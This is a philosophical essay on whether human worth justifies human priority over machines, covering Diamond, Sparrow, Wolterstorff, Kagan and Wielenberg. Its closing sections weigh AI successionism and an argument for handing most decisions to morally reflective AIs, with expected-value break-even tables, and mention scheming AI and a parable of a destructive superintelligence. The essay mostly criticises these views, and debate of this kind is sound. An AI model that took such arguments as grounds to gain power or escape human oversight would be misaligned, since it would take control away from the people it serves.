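Diamond (1978), in *Eating Meat and Eating People*, argued against Peter Singer and Tom Regan, who held that any being capable of suffering deserves equal consideration of its interests. They pointed out that people who deny this to animals for lacking reason or speech don't deny it to humans who lack them, a problem that the next section takes up. Diamond was also a vegetarian, but she thought rights and suffering were the wrong place to start. They can't explain why people don't eat amputated limbs or their dead, even when someone has died in a car accident and the flesh might be first class. They also give a vegetarian no reason to refuse to eat a cow that died in a lightning storm.

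Her other examples follow the same pattern. People hold a funeral for a child who lived two days, but not for a puppy. When Gradgrind, the schoolmaster in Dickens's *Hard Times*, calls a pupil "Girl number twenty", he fails to treat her as the kind of being that has a name. He does this without depriving her of something she has an interest in, as he would if he stole her inheritance. Diamond concludes that duties to human beings are "not justified by what human beings are", because having such duties is part of what gives people the idea of a human being.

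Step 1 of the grounding argument requires a worth that is prior to human responses and justifies them. If she is right, nobody needs such a worth, because moral thinking about humans begins with those responses.

Harcourt adds that the responses are "hard-wired" into human biology. Diamond doesn't say this, and she denies that evolutionary theory could reveal the difference she means between humans and animals. Harcourt would do better to drop the claim. If the responses have authority because evolution produced them, Lewis's objection to instinct applies. People may also have inherited a suspicion of strangers, and inheriting it wouldn't make it right.

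Diamond herself raises the most obvious objection to her account, which is that it might seem to justify slavery. She says that people learn what a human being is partly by sitting at a table where "WE eat THEM", and a child in a slave society would learn the difference between masters and slaves in much the same way. She answers that slaveholders withhold from slaves some of what they would normally give to people, and half know it. A hard-headed slaveholder may think his neighbour foolish for freeing his slaves on his deathbed, but would think him mad if he had freed his cows. She also cites George Orwell, who could not shoot a Fascist soldier in the Spanish Civil War because the man was running along a trench holding up his trousers. In both cases, a response that people already have conflicts with the way they treat someone.

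McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, thinks this kind of appeal gives custom far too much authority. Herodotus tells of Greeks who burned their dead and Callatians who ate theirs, each horrified by the other, which shows only that respect takes different forms. But McMahan also describes societies that saw no more reason to respect the corpses of other tribes than those of animals. They were mistaken, so people today may also be mistaken to limit such respect to humans. If people created the difference between humans and animals by the way they live and think, they can create better concepts and abandon it.

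McMahan is right that a practice can't justify itself. The deathbed example works because the slaveholder already sees his slaves as people to some extent, and Diamond would have little to appeal to in a society that felt nothing for outsiders. *Eating Meat and Reading Diamond* (2008) uses her work against the common view among philosophers that being human plays no important role in moral thinking. Her examples show that it does play an important role, but are less successful at showing that it should. But McMahan also relies on such responses. He says he would not eat his own dog if it died naturally, partly because of what his relation to the dog requires.

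Whether the responses justify anything depends on who is asking. Diamond admits that she has nothing to offer someone who lacks them altogether, and adds that Singer's principle of equality wouldn't move a Martian either. A machine might lack them too. But the grounding argument, in the sense that matters here, is about what humans have good reason to prefer. A machine government could feed and heal everyone, but replace their names with numbers and send the dead to the compost heap because that is efficient, all without causing pain or telling anyone about the compost. People who name their children and bury their parents would still have good reason not to want it, even without a theory of where human worth comes from. Bernard Williams's defence of loyalty to humanity develops a similar thought.

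This is a reason to want rulers who respect human ways of living, not necessarily human rulers. Gradgrind was human but did not respect them, and developers could train a machine to keep the funerals and the names.

### If people came to mourn machines

Diamond's account also makes it easy to imagine machines on the human side of the line. She says people give a pet "some part of the character of a person" by naming it, talking to it and letting it into the house. Their reason for doing so isn't that some capacity of the animal requires it. People who buy digital girlfriends may be doing something similar.

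In *The Turing Triage Test*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow asks when a choice between saving a human life and preserving a machine would be a real moral dilemma. Like Persico, he thinks accounts that base moral standing on capacities would favour machines. People would then always have to save the machine, so he rejects these accounts. He follows Diamond and others in tying the idea of a person to responses such as grief, remorse and sympathy. Someone who had to let a patient die might see the patient's face in dreams for years, and he thinks nobody could seriously be haunted like that by a machine.

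Sparrow's reason is that these responses make sense only towards creatures with expressive faces and living bodies. He imagines a machine like a filing cabinet, with lights that supposedly flash in one pattern when it is in pain and another when it is happy. People adjust their behaviour to spare it pain. Then the engineer says she was reading the wrong manual, and the patterns mean something else. People realise they cannot know what the cabinet feels, or whether it feels anything. Sparrow says that when a person has burned a hand, by contrast, people simply see the pain.

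This argument is persuasive about filing cabinets, but a defence that relies on faces again becomes weaker as machines improve. Harcourt mocks a robot that won a half marathon in Beijing for showing no pride or exhaustion on its face, yet engineers can give the next robot a more expressive face. Sparrow also requires flesh and blood, a requirement he admits is more controversial.

Sparrow knows that people already say a laptop is sulking. He argues that they don't mean it, because they don't think others callous for ignoring its moods. That is a good test, but it might show that some people now do mean what they say about machines. A woman who grieves for a chatbot companion after its maker shuts it down may well think the maker callous. Sparrow would say that she is misusing the language, but if millions of people talked as she does, that charge would be hard to sustain on a theory that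 takes the meaning of "person" from how people respond.

Harcourt could accept that machines would matter as humans do once enough people responded to them that way, but then human priority would depend on habits that companies make money by changing. Or he could say that the mourners are mistaken, but then he would need a standard other than people's responses, which he had hoped to do without.

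His best reply is probably that the responses come as a whole. Mourning a person goes with knowing that the person had parents, was always going to die and can't come back. If the maker can restore the chatbot from a backup, the woman's grief starts to look out of place, and she can notice this without theology or a list of capacities. This reply wouldn't exclude every possible machine, since one that could die for good might deserve mourning. But mourning a machine wouldn't mean agreeing to obey it, just as people who grieve for a dog haven't agreed to obey the dog.

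### Worth without superiority

Nathan Schneider, who studies media and technology, would rather stop comparing humans with machines. Friends keep telling him what sets humans apart, such as intention, morality, community or worship, but Schneider thinks AI systems already seem capable of some of these, and many humans don't worship. He also thinks such comparisons are dangerous. Following the theorist Sylvia Wynter, he argues that colonial rulers built the idea of "humanity" on superiority to other people, whom they could then enslave or kill. Diamond acknowledges something similar when she writes of a "dark side of human solidarity".

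Schneider appeals to the mystery of being human rather than to human superiority. He mentions a Confucian tradition that bases human value on roles and relationships, and he says that people with a sense of the divine can add that their lives are a gift. But he writes that "we matter because we matter," and he thinks anyone can accept most of his account, religious or not, because people have value to themselves and to each other.

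Schneider denies that worth depends on ability, which is enough to answer someone who infers that machines deserve more because they can do more. But his argument gives humans no priority, since a machine that valued itself could make the same argument. Schneider may not mind that, because he is defending human worth, not human rank. He adds that no robot overlords could take this worth away. If he is right, people would be worth just as much under machine rule, and their reason to resist it would have to come from how the machines might treat them or from what is wrong with having overlords at all.

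## Nicholas Wolterstorff on whether human worth depends on God's love

Nicholas Wolterstorff, an American philosopher and a Christian in the Reformed tradition, would not be satisfied with the claim that we matter because we matter. He thinks things don't have worth "willy-nilly". An essay deserves an A because of something about the essay, and if every human being has a dignity that nobody may violate, something about every human being must account for it. In *Justice: Rights and Wrongs* (2008), he argues that God's love could account for this dignity, and that secular philosophers have found nothing that could. This is probably the most developed defence of the strong version of step 2. *Can Human Rights Survive Secularization?* (Wolterstorff 2009) condenses the argument, which takes up about a hundred pages of the book, into a lecture.

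Wolterstorff starts with rights, which he says are always rights to some good treatment. But people have no right to most of the good treatment they would enjoy. He would love the Rijksmuseum to give him Rembrandt's *The Jewish Bride* for his living room, and the museum doesn't wrong him by keeping it. He explains the difference by people's worth. Some ways of treating people don't fit their worth, and people have a right to whatever treatment is needed to respect it. A human right is a right somebody has just by being human. The United Nations declarations base such rights on dignity but give no basis for dignity itself. According to Wolterstorff, the drafters discussed the question, disagreed and decided to stay silent.

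Wolterstorff requires an account of human worth to identify a feature that every human has, that no non-human has, and that gives the most impaired human more worth than any animal. He was thinking of porpoises and chimpanzees, but these requirements exclude machines too. So his question already assumes that humans have something special. A theory on which a human and a machine have equal worth would fail his test, but it might still be true.

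### The seesaw

Wolterstorff says that nearly all secular accounts of human worth base it on a capacity. The most common account comes from Kant and bases it on rational agency, the capacity to act for reasons. But chimpanzees and porpoises seem to have some of that capacity. A philosopher can instead require the capacity to form, follow and revise a plan of life. That excludes porpoises, but it also excludes a woman with advanced dementia who no longer knows her own children.

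To include her, the philosopher can say that having once had the capacity is enough. Infants never had it, so the theory also has to count anyone who will have it if they mature. That still leaves out people with severe mental impairments from birth. As a last resort, the philosopher can count anyone who belongs to a species whose properly formed adults can plan their lives. Every human then qualifies and no animal does, but Wolterstorff doubts that this feature gives anyone much worth, because a chimpanzee that can actually act for a reason has something more impressive. He calls this process a seesaw, since a capacity impressive enough to explain dignity leaves some humans out, and if the philosopher loosens the connection to that capacity enough to include them, the theory no longer explains their dignity.

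Some philosophers accept the exclusions. James Griffin stipulated that only beings who can choose and pursue a worthwhile life have human rights, which excludes infants. Walters (2026), in *Love and the Basis of Dignity*, objects that dignity would then come and go during a person's life. A man would lack it as a baby, acquire it later, lose it after a cardiac arrest, regain it on leaving hospital and lose it again to dementia. On Griffin's view, a machine that chose and pursued its own ends would seem to have a better claim to human rights than a baby.

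Wolterstorff himself suggests a secular alternative, that having human nature might be enough for human worth. The woman with dementia still has it, since otherwise nobody could say that anything had gone wrong with her. But he compares human nature to the design of a car, and a good design doesn't make a wrecked car worth keeping. If one neighbour owns a splendid example of some model and another owns one that every mechanic advises scrapping, Wolterstorff would scrap the second, and he would take a working Ford over a BMW that won't run.

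This is the weakest part of his case. People want cars for driving, so a car that can never run can't serve its purpose, but it isn't obvious that human beings have a purpose in that sense. Wolterstorff expects readers to disagree about the analogy, and in The Immanent Frame's *Secular accounts* (2009) he allows that some will find the human-nature account adequate. He was replying to Simone Chambers, who had complained in *Do good philosophers make good citizens?* (2009), also in The Immanent Frame, that his discussion of secular philosophy was "brief and almost perfunctory". He answered that he very much wanted there to be a successful Kantian account and would like to learn how it would go.

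He also concedes that Kantian accounts are "entirely adequate" for humans who can plan their lives. So in his view, most adults have enough worth to ground their rights whether or not God exists. On the strong version of step 2 of the grounding argument, no human life has independent worth without God. Wolterstorff defends only the narrower claim that, without God, nobody can explain the worth of *some* humans. He bases even this claim on the failure of the theories he knows, and he admits in the lecture that somebody might come up with a better one. A sceptic can't cite him to show that an atheist's own life has no worth. But a capable machine might also have the kind of worth that he thinks able adults have without God.

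In an earlier lecture with the same title, *Can Human Rights Survive Secularization?* (2008), Wolterstorff discusses Richard Rorty, who thought that people with a culture of human rights need only cultivate sympathy, without explaining why humans have worth. Diamond's modes of response might seem to serve the same purpose. Wolterstorff replies that a man who thinks the woman in his power deserves no better may enjoy hearing her scream. Her face and voice won't stop him, because his belief about her makes them irrelevant. This is a good objection to relying on sympathy alone. But plenty of slaveholders believed that God had made their slaves, and that belief didn't stop them either. Wolterstorff's fear that rights will erode as faith declines is also a prediction about behaviour, which could come true even if human worth had a good secular ground.

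### Worth that love bestows

Pope Leo's encyclical grounds equal dignity in the image of God. Wolterstorff thinks the image is not enough, because theologians usually explain it as a likeness to God in some capacity, such as reason, or in a role that requires such a capacity. On either account, the woman with dementia has lost the image, a conclusion most Christian theologians would reject. If the image is just the possession of human nature, she keeps it, but then the problem of the broken car returns. So Wolterstorff proposes that her worth depends on God's love for her, a relation that requires no ability on her part.

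Most kinds of love don't create worth. Love as attraction responds to worth that is already there. Benevolence improves people's lives only through what it gives them, so a hungry man would be just as well off if the same meal came from somebody with no kindness. Wolterstorff first relied on love as attachment, which Redmond (2017) describes in *Against Wolterstorff's Theistic Attempt to Ground Human Rights*. A boy named Nathan knows that his stuffed animal is ugly and that others are nicer, but he loves it because he has bonded with it. *Righting Wrongs and Wronging Rights*, in First Things, includes Paul Weithman's comparison to *The Velveteen Rabbit*, the children's book in which a child's love makes a toy real.

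Bestowed worth is worth that something has because of how somebody regards it, not because of its own merits. If God loves every human permanently and equally, every human has the same great worth. Dementia can't remove that worth, since it doesn't depend on memory or reason.

But if somebody burns Nathan's toy, they wrong Nathan, not the toy. By the same reasoning, if the woman with dementia matters because God is attached to her, a nurse who hits her wrongs God, but this doesn't yet show that the nurse wrongs *her*. Wolterstorff had seen some advantage in the connection with God. In the earlier lecture he quotes Calvin's claim that nobody can injure his brother "without wounding God himself", and he doubts that any secular theory could restrain people as powerfully. But a right belongs to the person who would be wronged if it were violated. Walters makes a similar point with Michelangelo's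 *David*. Smashing the statue with a sledgehammer would be wrong, but it would not wrong the statue. Someone who breaks a promise to his mother, however, wrongs her. Wolterstorff eventually agreed that attachment could not explain why mistreating a person wrongs that person.

Wolterstorff replaced it with the desire for friendship. He imagines a good and lonely monarch who picks a few subjects as friends, and they regard the friendship as an honour. If someone the monarch passed over says "Big deal!" to one of them, Wolterstorff thinks this snub wrongs the friend in a way that wasn't possible before the friendship. He infers that the honour has raised the friend's worth. He argues that because God desires friendship with every human, God honours all of them and so gives them all worth.

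Redmond calls the lucky subject James and changes the story. Suppose the monarch never wanted James's friendship, but James and his acquaintance both believe he did. The sneer seems to wrong James in the same way, so the monarch's actual desire makes no difference. Or suppose James has won a new car and the acquaintance says "Big deal!" about it. This is just as rude, though nobody thinks the car has made James worth more. James already had worth, and the acquaintance shows contempt for something good in James's life.

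These replies show that Wolterstorff has given no good reason to think that honour bestows worth, but they don't rule out that it does. A theist could hold, without further argument, that being the object of God's friendship gives a creature worth. That would be a moral truth with no explanation, though, and Wolterstorff had asked secular philosophers for an explanation.

### Does God love humans because they have worth?

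Plato's question in the *Euthyphro* applies to worth as well as duty: does God love humans because they have worth, or do they have worth because God loves them? Jordan Wessling put this problem to Wolterstorff, and Ballard (2024) summarizes it in *Incarnational Human Dignity*. If the worth comes first, God's love isn't needed to explain it. If the love comes first, it seems arbitrary, since God could just as well have chosen rabbits. Robert Adams's appeal to God's good nature helps less here than it did with commands, because it doesn't show which creatures a good God would choose.

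A theist who thinks God's love gives people their worth can say that God may have some other reason to love them. Ballard imagines somebody who picks up a battered desk from the roadside because sanding and refinishing could make it beautiful. God might likewise love people for what they can become. In Wolterstorff's later version, God seeks friendship only with creatures who could return it. Humans, unlike crocodiles, can do this by nature, and God can restore the ability to the woman with dementia after her death. Ballard adds that even an arbitrary choice can be an honour. If Lincoln had picked one adviser's pen at random to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, that adviser could still be proud of it for life.

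A theist who thinks that God responds to something valuable in humans has to identify something that would not exist without God. Ballard suggests the potential for glorification, which means at least becoming morally excellent and being healed of whatever prevents a fully human life. Without God, very few people would come close to moral greatness, and somebody with a permanent cognitive impairment would never have the chance. So even if this potential gives humans worth apart from God's love, an atheist can't use it to explain human worth. God's love would then add to that worth, and Ballard sees nothing wrong with dignity having two sources.

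The appeal to potential is the better answer, because it gives God a reason to love people without making him irrelevant. But it changes the theory by making human worth depend at least partly on what people can become, and Wolterstorff had dismissed secular theories that relied on a distant relation to a capacity. He could reply that the relation is now less distant, because if Christianity is true, the woman with dementia will think and love again, whereas a defender of the secular theory can only point out that other members of her species do.

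Wessling's own version of the dilemma, which Wollen explains and endorses in wollenblog's *Does God Ground Human Rights?*, is about whether God had to love all humans. If he didn't have to, he could have not loved anyone with Alzheimer's disease, and they would then have had no dignity. Few defenders of human dignity would accept that. If he had to love all humans, something about them presumably made it necessary, and that could explain their dignity by itself.

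Vallier (2023), in *Human rights and divine holiness*, makes a similar complaint, although he is a theist too. He thinks that on Wolterstorff's theory God's love "floats free" of human nature and so can't explain why everyone has rights. He proposes instead that God made human nature holy by giving it one of God's essential properties, the capacity to love. Every human is therefore holy, including those who can no longer love anyone. This makes God's love less arbitrary, but the worth that an individual's own abilities don't supply must again come from membership of a kind. Vallier also accepts that there would be no morality if God did not exist, but he adds that there would be nothing else either, and that atheists can perceive other people's worth perfectly well without knowing its source.

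### Whether God could love a machine

Nathan's stuffed animal is an artefact that can't reason or feel and isn't attractive. Wolterstorff chose it to illustrate how love can give worth to something that hasn't earned it. On that version of his theory, God could become attached to a machine, which would then have worth on the same terms as a human.

The friendship version is stricter, since God would seek friendship only with something that could return it. But a machine that could keep a confidence and care how someone's day went would be a much better candidate than a crocodile. A theist could deny that any machine will ever really care about anyone, and may be right, but that is a claim about machine minds, and the account of God's love does not support it.

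Wollen's own objection, on wollenblog, is that an omnipotent God could improve the brain of an ape named Chunky until she was capable of friendship with him. Even if she were then no longer an ape, Wollen argues, she would still be Chunky, so God already has a reason to want her as a friend. The same reasoning applies to a simple chatbot, which its developers may soon upgrade without a miracle. If the possibility of improvement counts, the chatbot has a claim on God's friendship now. If it doesn't, the woman with dementia seems to lose her claim, because she also needs God to change her brain. Wolterstorff could reply that God would be restoring her to what humans are by nature, but turning Chunky into something new. But then human nature makes the crucial difference, and Wolterstorff had argued that it has too little worth to do so.

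Believers who want to put humans first would do better to point to something God has done for humans alone. Christians believe God became human in Jesus. Wolterstorff briefly mentions this as an extraordinary honour, and Ballard builds a theory on it. Ballard imagines a celebrated Allied captain who could rest his troops on any of several farms and chooses one Dutch farmer's land. The farmer will tell the story for years. If the whole village owned the land, the mayor and the milkmaid could both be proud that the captain chose it. Ballard argues that God similarly used human nature to save the world, so everyone who has that nature shares the honour, including people in comas and people who resent God.

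Christians believe that God became human. No machine has received this honour, however clever or kind it is, so Christians have a reason to think that humans have a distinction that machines lack. This reason isn't available to Jews, Muslims or other theists who reject the incarnation. It also doesn't show that humans should rule, because being honoured doesn't give anyone a right to govern others.

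The image of God may be more useful than God's love for deciding who should rule, and not just who matters. Ballard reports that many biblical scholars now understand the image as an office of dominion over creation. Wolterstorff objects that such a role requires capacities, but Ballard answers that people can hold an office without being able to perform its duties, as a king with dementia is still king. On this reading, a believer could regard handing the world to machines as neglect of duty. But a king who can't perform his duties usually gets a regent, and a machine might govern creation on behalf of humans who kept only the title, like the figureheads in David Duvenaud's comparison. To rule that out, the believer has to add that God forbids humans to delegate the office.

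### Shelly Kagan on beings that could have been persons

Shelly Kagan, a moral philosopher at Yale, has a theory that gives the woman with dementia a special standing without mentioning God. He long accepted Peter Singer's charge that nearly everyone is a speciesist, but in "What's Wrong with Speciesism?" (2016) he argues that most people aren't. The Uehiro Centre's *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, a report on a lecture by Kagan, mentions his example of Superman. Nobody thinks Superman matters less because he isn't human. Kagan concludes that people care whether someone is a person, roughly a rational and self-aware being, and not what species they belong to. Singer, in *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, replies that Kagan has misconstrued his argument, and maintains that people do discount animals' interests merely because the animals aren't human.

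If only persons had the higher standing, the woman with dementia would lose it. Kagan therefore suggests that it also matters whether a being *could have been* a person, a view he calls modal personism. A child who suffers a severe brain injury before birth may never become a person but would have become one without the injury, whereas a dog could never have been one. On this view, the child has a higher standing than the dog even if their abilities are the same, though perhaps not as high as an actual person's. The woman with dementia also has a higher standing than the dog, because she would still be a person if she hadn't fallen ill.

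This fits the common feeling that something terrible has happened to her but not to the dog. Yet it is hard to see why a lost possibility should give her a higher standing now, since a man who could have won the lottery isn't rich. Kagan saw that he needed to "go beyond the mere appeal to brute intuition". *Pessimism About Motivating Modal Personism* quotes those words and then argues that the prospects of doing so are poor. Lloyd, in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, thinks that even the intuitions support Kagan less than they first seem to. Wolterstorff's seesaw suggests the same doubt, because "could have been a person" is another loosened relation to an impressive capacity.

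In *On 'Modal Personism'*, McMahan also questions how many humans the theory covers. He argues that its scope is much narrower than it looks on one plausible account of what makes somebody the same individual. The difficulty is clearest with severe genetic conditions. If a girl's genes had been different enough for her to become a person, that person might have been a different child her parents could have had. McMahan adds that the theory can't simply include every being that still has the potential to become a person, because it would then have implausible implications about abortion and some animals.

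Kagan's theory gives humans no priority over a machine that is a person, because such a machine would be in Superman's position. It would matter as much as any healthy adult and perhaps more than the woman with dementia. Now suppose that a developer runs out of money and stops training a less capable system that would have become a person a month later. If the system can already feel something, it seems to be a modal person too. One could reply that the finished system would have been a different machine, but nobody has settled how much a machine can change and still be the same one.

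### Erik Wielenberg on moral facts without a further ground

Erik Wielenberg's *Robust Ethics* (2014) rejects the assumption that worth always needs a deeper explanation. According to Suikkanen's review of the book, Wielenberg thinks that the basic moral facts hold in every possible world and that nothing outside morality makes them true. For example, it might just be a fact that torturing somebody for fun is wrong.

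This can look like giving up, and Danaher (2014), who shares the view, admits in *Is there a defensible atheistic account of moral values?* that it is hard to support directly and that its defenders mostly argue against the alternatives. Wielenberg takes the theistic alternatives seriously, which Cuneo's review of *Robust Ethics* counts among the book's distinguishing features. Wielenberg's main reply to theists is that they need basic moral facts too, since they say that God is good but not that anything further makes him good. If they also say that God's love gives humans worth, one can ask why the love of a good being should do that. Wolterstorff himself says that it is "somewhat mysterious" how honour bestows worth.

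Wielenberg is right about this. A theist can't object to basic moral facts as such, but can still argue that God is a better place for explanation to end. God is one being, while Wielenberg seems to need a separate necessary connection for every feature that matters morally. A theist can reasonably ask why, for example, the capacity to reflect is connected with having rights in every possible world. Moral Apologetics' *God and Cosmos, Chapter 4, Part II (Moral Value)* mentions that Wielenberg distinguishes three ways in which moral properties depend on other properties, but at some point he too has to say that certain features just do make a being matter. Whether ending with one God is simpler than ending with many moral truths depends on how simple one thinks God is.

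Wielenberg answers Wolterstorff in *Three Sources of Human Dignity* (2022). He proposes three sources of human worth, so that people who lack one may still have another, and he sees no good reason to insist that everyone has equal dignity. Wolterstorff can't easily object to unequal dignity, because he says in his exchange with Chambers that differences in worth don't threaten human rights as long as everyone has a certain minimum. The woman with dementia needs only enough worth to make it wrong to neglect or torture her, not as much as her doctor has. But if worth can vary, Persico's worry about cleverer machines outranking humans returns, unless Wielenberg sets a threshold above which reflection adds no further worth.

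A secular realist could also claim that it is a basic fact that every human has a special worth. But somebody else could claim, with as little argument, that machines have more. People would find the claim about humans more plausible, but evolution would probably have made it seem plausible to them whether or not it was true.

Walters tries to give a reason by arguing that whatever is fit to be loved is valuable, and that all human beings are fit to be loved in a distinctive way. The parents of a child with severe cognitive disabilities aren't making a mistake when they love her as much as her brother. Unlike Wolterstorff, Walters treats love as evidence of worth and not as its source, so he doesn't need to appeal to God's love. But people love chatbots too, and he would have to explain why that love is misplaced when the parents' love isn't. If he answers that chatbots aren't human, he assumes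 the special importance of being human that he set out to support.

### The woman and the machine

Suppose the hospital treating the woman with dementia also runs a machine that reasons, plans its own life and seems to care about its friends. The table shows what each theory implies about the woman and the machine, although none of the three philosophers had this comparison in mind.

| Theory | The woman with advanced dementia | The capable machine |
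|---|---|---|
| Wolterstorff: God's love | Has the same worth as every other human | Has worth if its abilities are real, and more if God loves it |
| Kagan: modal personism | Has a higher standing than an animal, perhaps lower than a person's | Has a person's full standing if it is a person |
| Wielenberg: basic moral facts | Has worth from at least one source, perhaps less than other people | Has rights if it has the right reflective capacities |

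Suppose the power fails, and the hospital can keep only one of them going. If the machine is a person and would be lost for good, Kagan's theory seems to favour saving it. Wielenberg's might too, depending on how he weighs the different sources of worth. Wolterstorff's theory gives the staff a strong reason to save the woman, but it favours her over the machine only if God doesn't love the machine in the same way. A Christian who accepts Ballard's account can add that the woman shares her nature with Christ. Someone who thinks it obvious that the staff should save her has some reason to prefer a theistic theory, though they might instead doubt that the machine is a person.

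Wolterstorff's account of human worth doesn't settle who should run the hospital. He thinks the woman has as much worth as the daughter who now makes her medical decisions, and he can still accept that the daughter should make them. A machine that made such decisions well for everyone could respect the worth that he says God gives to all humans. Most adults would still object because, unlike the woman, they can run their own lives. Their objection rests on the capacity to form, follow and revise a plan of life, which Wolterstorff thinks gives people worth even if there is no God.

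## A moral realist's case for handing decisions to machines

The objection that adults can run their own lives is less persuasive to people who think humanity as a whole has managed badly, such as Richard Sutton, the computer scientist who is open to a successor species. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to AI or AI-augmented humans is inevitable. He argued that no government or organisation can decide for humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

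That is a forecast, and something inevitable can still be terrible. To show that people should welcome succession, Sutton asks them to take "the point of view of the universe". From that view he sees four great stages (stars, planets, life and now designed minds), and he thinks humans should be proud of starting the fourth. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, he also calls for courage and a sense of adventure.

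One outcome can be better from a universal point of view only if some things are good whatever anyone wants. Yet when Patel suggested giving AI systems "prosocial values", Sutton asked whether there are any universal values that everyone can agree on. He may have meant only that people disagree, which a moral realist can accept. But if he doubts that anything is good whatever people want, then someone who feels horror where he feels pride isn't making a mistake. Sutton half admits this when he says that it seems to be our choice whether to celebrate AIs as offspring or recoil from them. He also argues, more modestly, that one species on one planet shouldn't feel entitled to control the future, especially with a record like ours. Patel replied that a Russian tired of the tsar still had good reason to ask what would replace him.

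Larry Page, who reportedly called Elon Musk a speciesist, expected many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources until the best one won. If "best" just means the one that wins, this gives us no reason to want that outcome, since a virus can win too. Daniel Faggella wants a "worthy successor", which requires more than winning, and on his podcast, The Trajectory, he interviews researchers and policy people about how to define and create one. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes a definition from Vox that makes the moral claim explicit: successionists believe AIs could become our moral superiors, so it would be wrong to hold them down. Torres complains that the label hides a larger group, who reject AI successionism but want enhanced or uploaded versions of themselves to replace the biological species. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction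 and AI*, are more reluctant. They hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve them, but suggest that if extinction were close, a successor might preserve that value and hand it down.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone if companies keep racing to build it. They answer successionists in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They do care about such values. They would like humanity to one day build minds that surpass it, and they would be glad to see a future full of strange alien civilisations. But they think most possible minds don't share this taste for variety, so a superintelligence built in a hurry would probably use up everything within reach and leave no room for anyone else. In a parable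 by Soares, an AI burns every child for fuel and then fills galaxies with elaborate puppet shows that nobody watches. The AI feels nothing and has long since had itself taken apart.

This is a strong reply to Page because one can accept his point that machines could matter and still deny that the winner would be worth having. But it doesn't show that humans should stay in charge of a machine that was worth having.

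### The case for a handoff

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) supposes that such a machine exists and argues that it should make most high-stakes decisions. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, a blogger who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought. He has argued elsewhere that nothing would matter if moral realism were false, but here he tries to persuade anti-realists too. He isn't asking for human extinction, and he thinks the handoff could happen gradually and legally. If digital minds deserve political rights and become very numerous, they will eventually outvote humans, much as each generation takes over from the last.

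He expects machines to be better than humans in three ways. They could be more virtuous, since developers, unlike evolution, can aim at virtue. He suspects that if Claude were coherent enough to be president, he would generally prefer its decisions to those of most presidents. Machines could also be more competent at problems such as dividing the resources of space without wasting them in a race, or stopping small groups from threatening whole civilisations. And they could decide before a problem has changed, which humans may be too slow to do during explosive technological progress.

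Bentham's Bulldog argues against keeping a human in charge with a machine as adviser, which he compares to giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. He also thinks people would ignore the advice that mattered most. Many people already believe eating meat is wrong but still eat it, so he doubts they would give up much if a machine told them that wild animals or digital minds were suffering.

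The chess comparison is of limited help because people disagree about what counts as winning in politics, and a veto is partly a way of having a say in that. In chess, everyone agrees about what counts as checkmate, so everyone can see that Carlsen is better than the beginner. The point about ignored advice is better. Nearly everyone thinks past societies went badly wrong about slavery and torture. Anyone who thinks so should expect to be wrong about something now, and may not like being told what it is.

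He sets six conditions for handing over most critical decisions. People should have strong evidence that the AIs aren't secretly scheming. The AIs should be good at moral philosophy and willing to change their minds, and they should not want to lock in their present values. They should have stable preferences, which he says current systems lack. They should be vastly more intelligent than humans. Finally, they should have a record of good decisions on smaller matters, such as running a company, and then spend a period advising humans, who would still make the big decisions. He would also like an early handoff to be reversible, through something like a constitutional convention. Hardly anyone would object to these conditions, but they make the thesis much less dramatic, because someone can accept all of it and still oppose every handoff proposed this century.

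### What the guesses imply

The essay compares three futures. In an optimal world, the universe's resources are used according to the right values. In a compromise world, they are used according to a bargain among reasonable values. In an unguided world, nobody aims at either, and things go on roughly as they do now. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a well-executed handoff to machines leads to the optimal world if moral realism is true and to the compromise world if it isn't. If humanity never hands over decisions, he guesses, it gets the unguided world. He also guesses that the compromise world is worth less than a tenth of the optimal one, and the unguided world less than a tenth of the compromise.

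He expects such steep drops because small moral errors become enormous when a civilisation can fill galaxies. Totalists, for example, think the best population is the one with the most total welfare. Critical-level theorists think an extra happy life improves the world only if its happiness passes some threshold. If the most efficient way to produce welfare is to create vast numbers of people whose lives are barely worth living, totalists should want exactly that. Totalists might then think the critical-level theorists' ideal world has only about 1% of the value possible, and critical-level theorists might think the totalists' ideal world is worse than nothing. If no moral facts settle the matter, he would have machines act like a parliament, in which totalists would get half the seats if half of humanity would be totalists after reflection.

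The essay doesn't give the chance of success that would justify a handoff, but its guesses can be used for an illustrative calculation. Let the optimal world be worth 100, the compromise 10, the unguided world 1 and a failed handoff 0. If there are moral facts, a handoff with a chance *p* of success is worth 100*p* on average. That equals 1, the value of never handing over, when *p* is 1%. If there are no moral facts, success is worth only 10, and the break-even chance is 10%. Someone who gives realism even odds should value success at 55 on average, which puts the break-even chance at just under 2%.

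These thresholds are very low because a failed handoff, which might mean human extinction, scores zero, only one point worse than carrying on as we are. If failure scores −*L* instead, the break-even chance is (1 + *L*)/(100 + *L*) with moral facts and (1 + *L*)/(10 + *L*) without them.

| Value of a failed handoff | Break-even chance if there are moral facts | Break-even chance if there are none |
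|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| −10 | 10% | 55% |
| −50 | 34% | 85% |
| −100 | 51% | 92% |

It could easily be right to assign failure a large negative number, since a machine with bad values might create about as much suffering as a good one would create happiness.

Counting human survival for its own sake has the same effect. Suppose survival is worth 50 points, and humans survive in the unguided world and after a successful handoff but not after a failed one. With moral facts, success is then worth 150, the unguided world 51 and failure 0, so the break-even chance of success is again 34%. Without moral facts it is 85%. If a successful handoff also replaced humanity, it would not earn the 50 points for survival. The break-even chance with moral facts would then rise to 51%. Without moral facts no handoff could be worth it, because even one certain to succeed would be worth only 10, less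 than the unguided world's 51.

So the argument depends heavily on moral realism and equally on how much someone minds losing humanity. But a realist can't simply assume the 50 points. If survival has that much value in itself, that is another moral fact, and the machines might report that survival doesn't have that much value.

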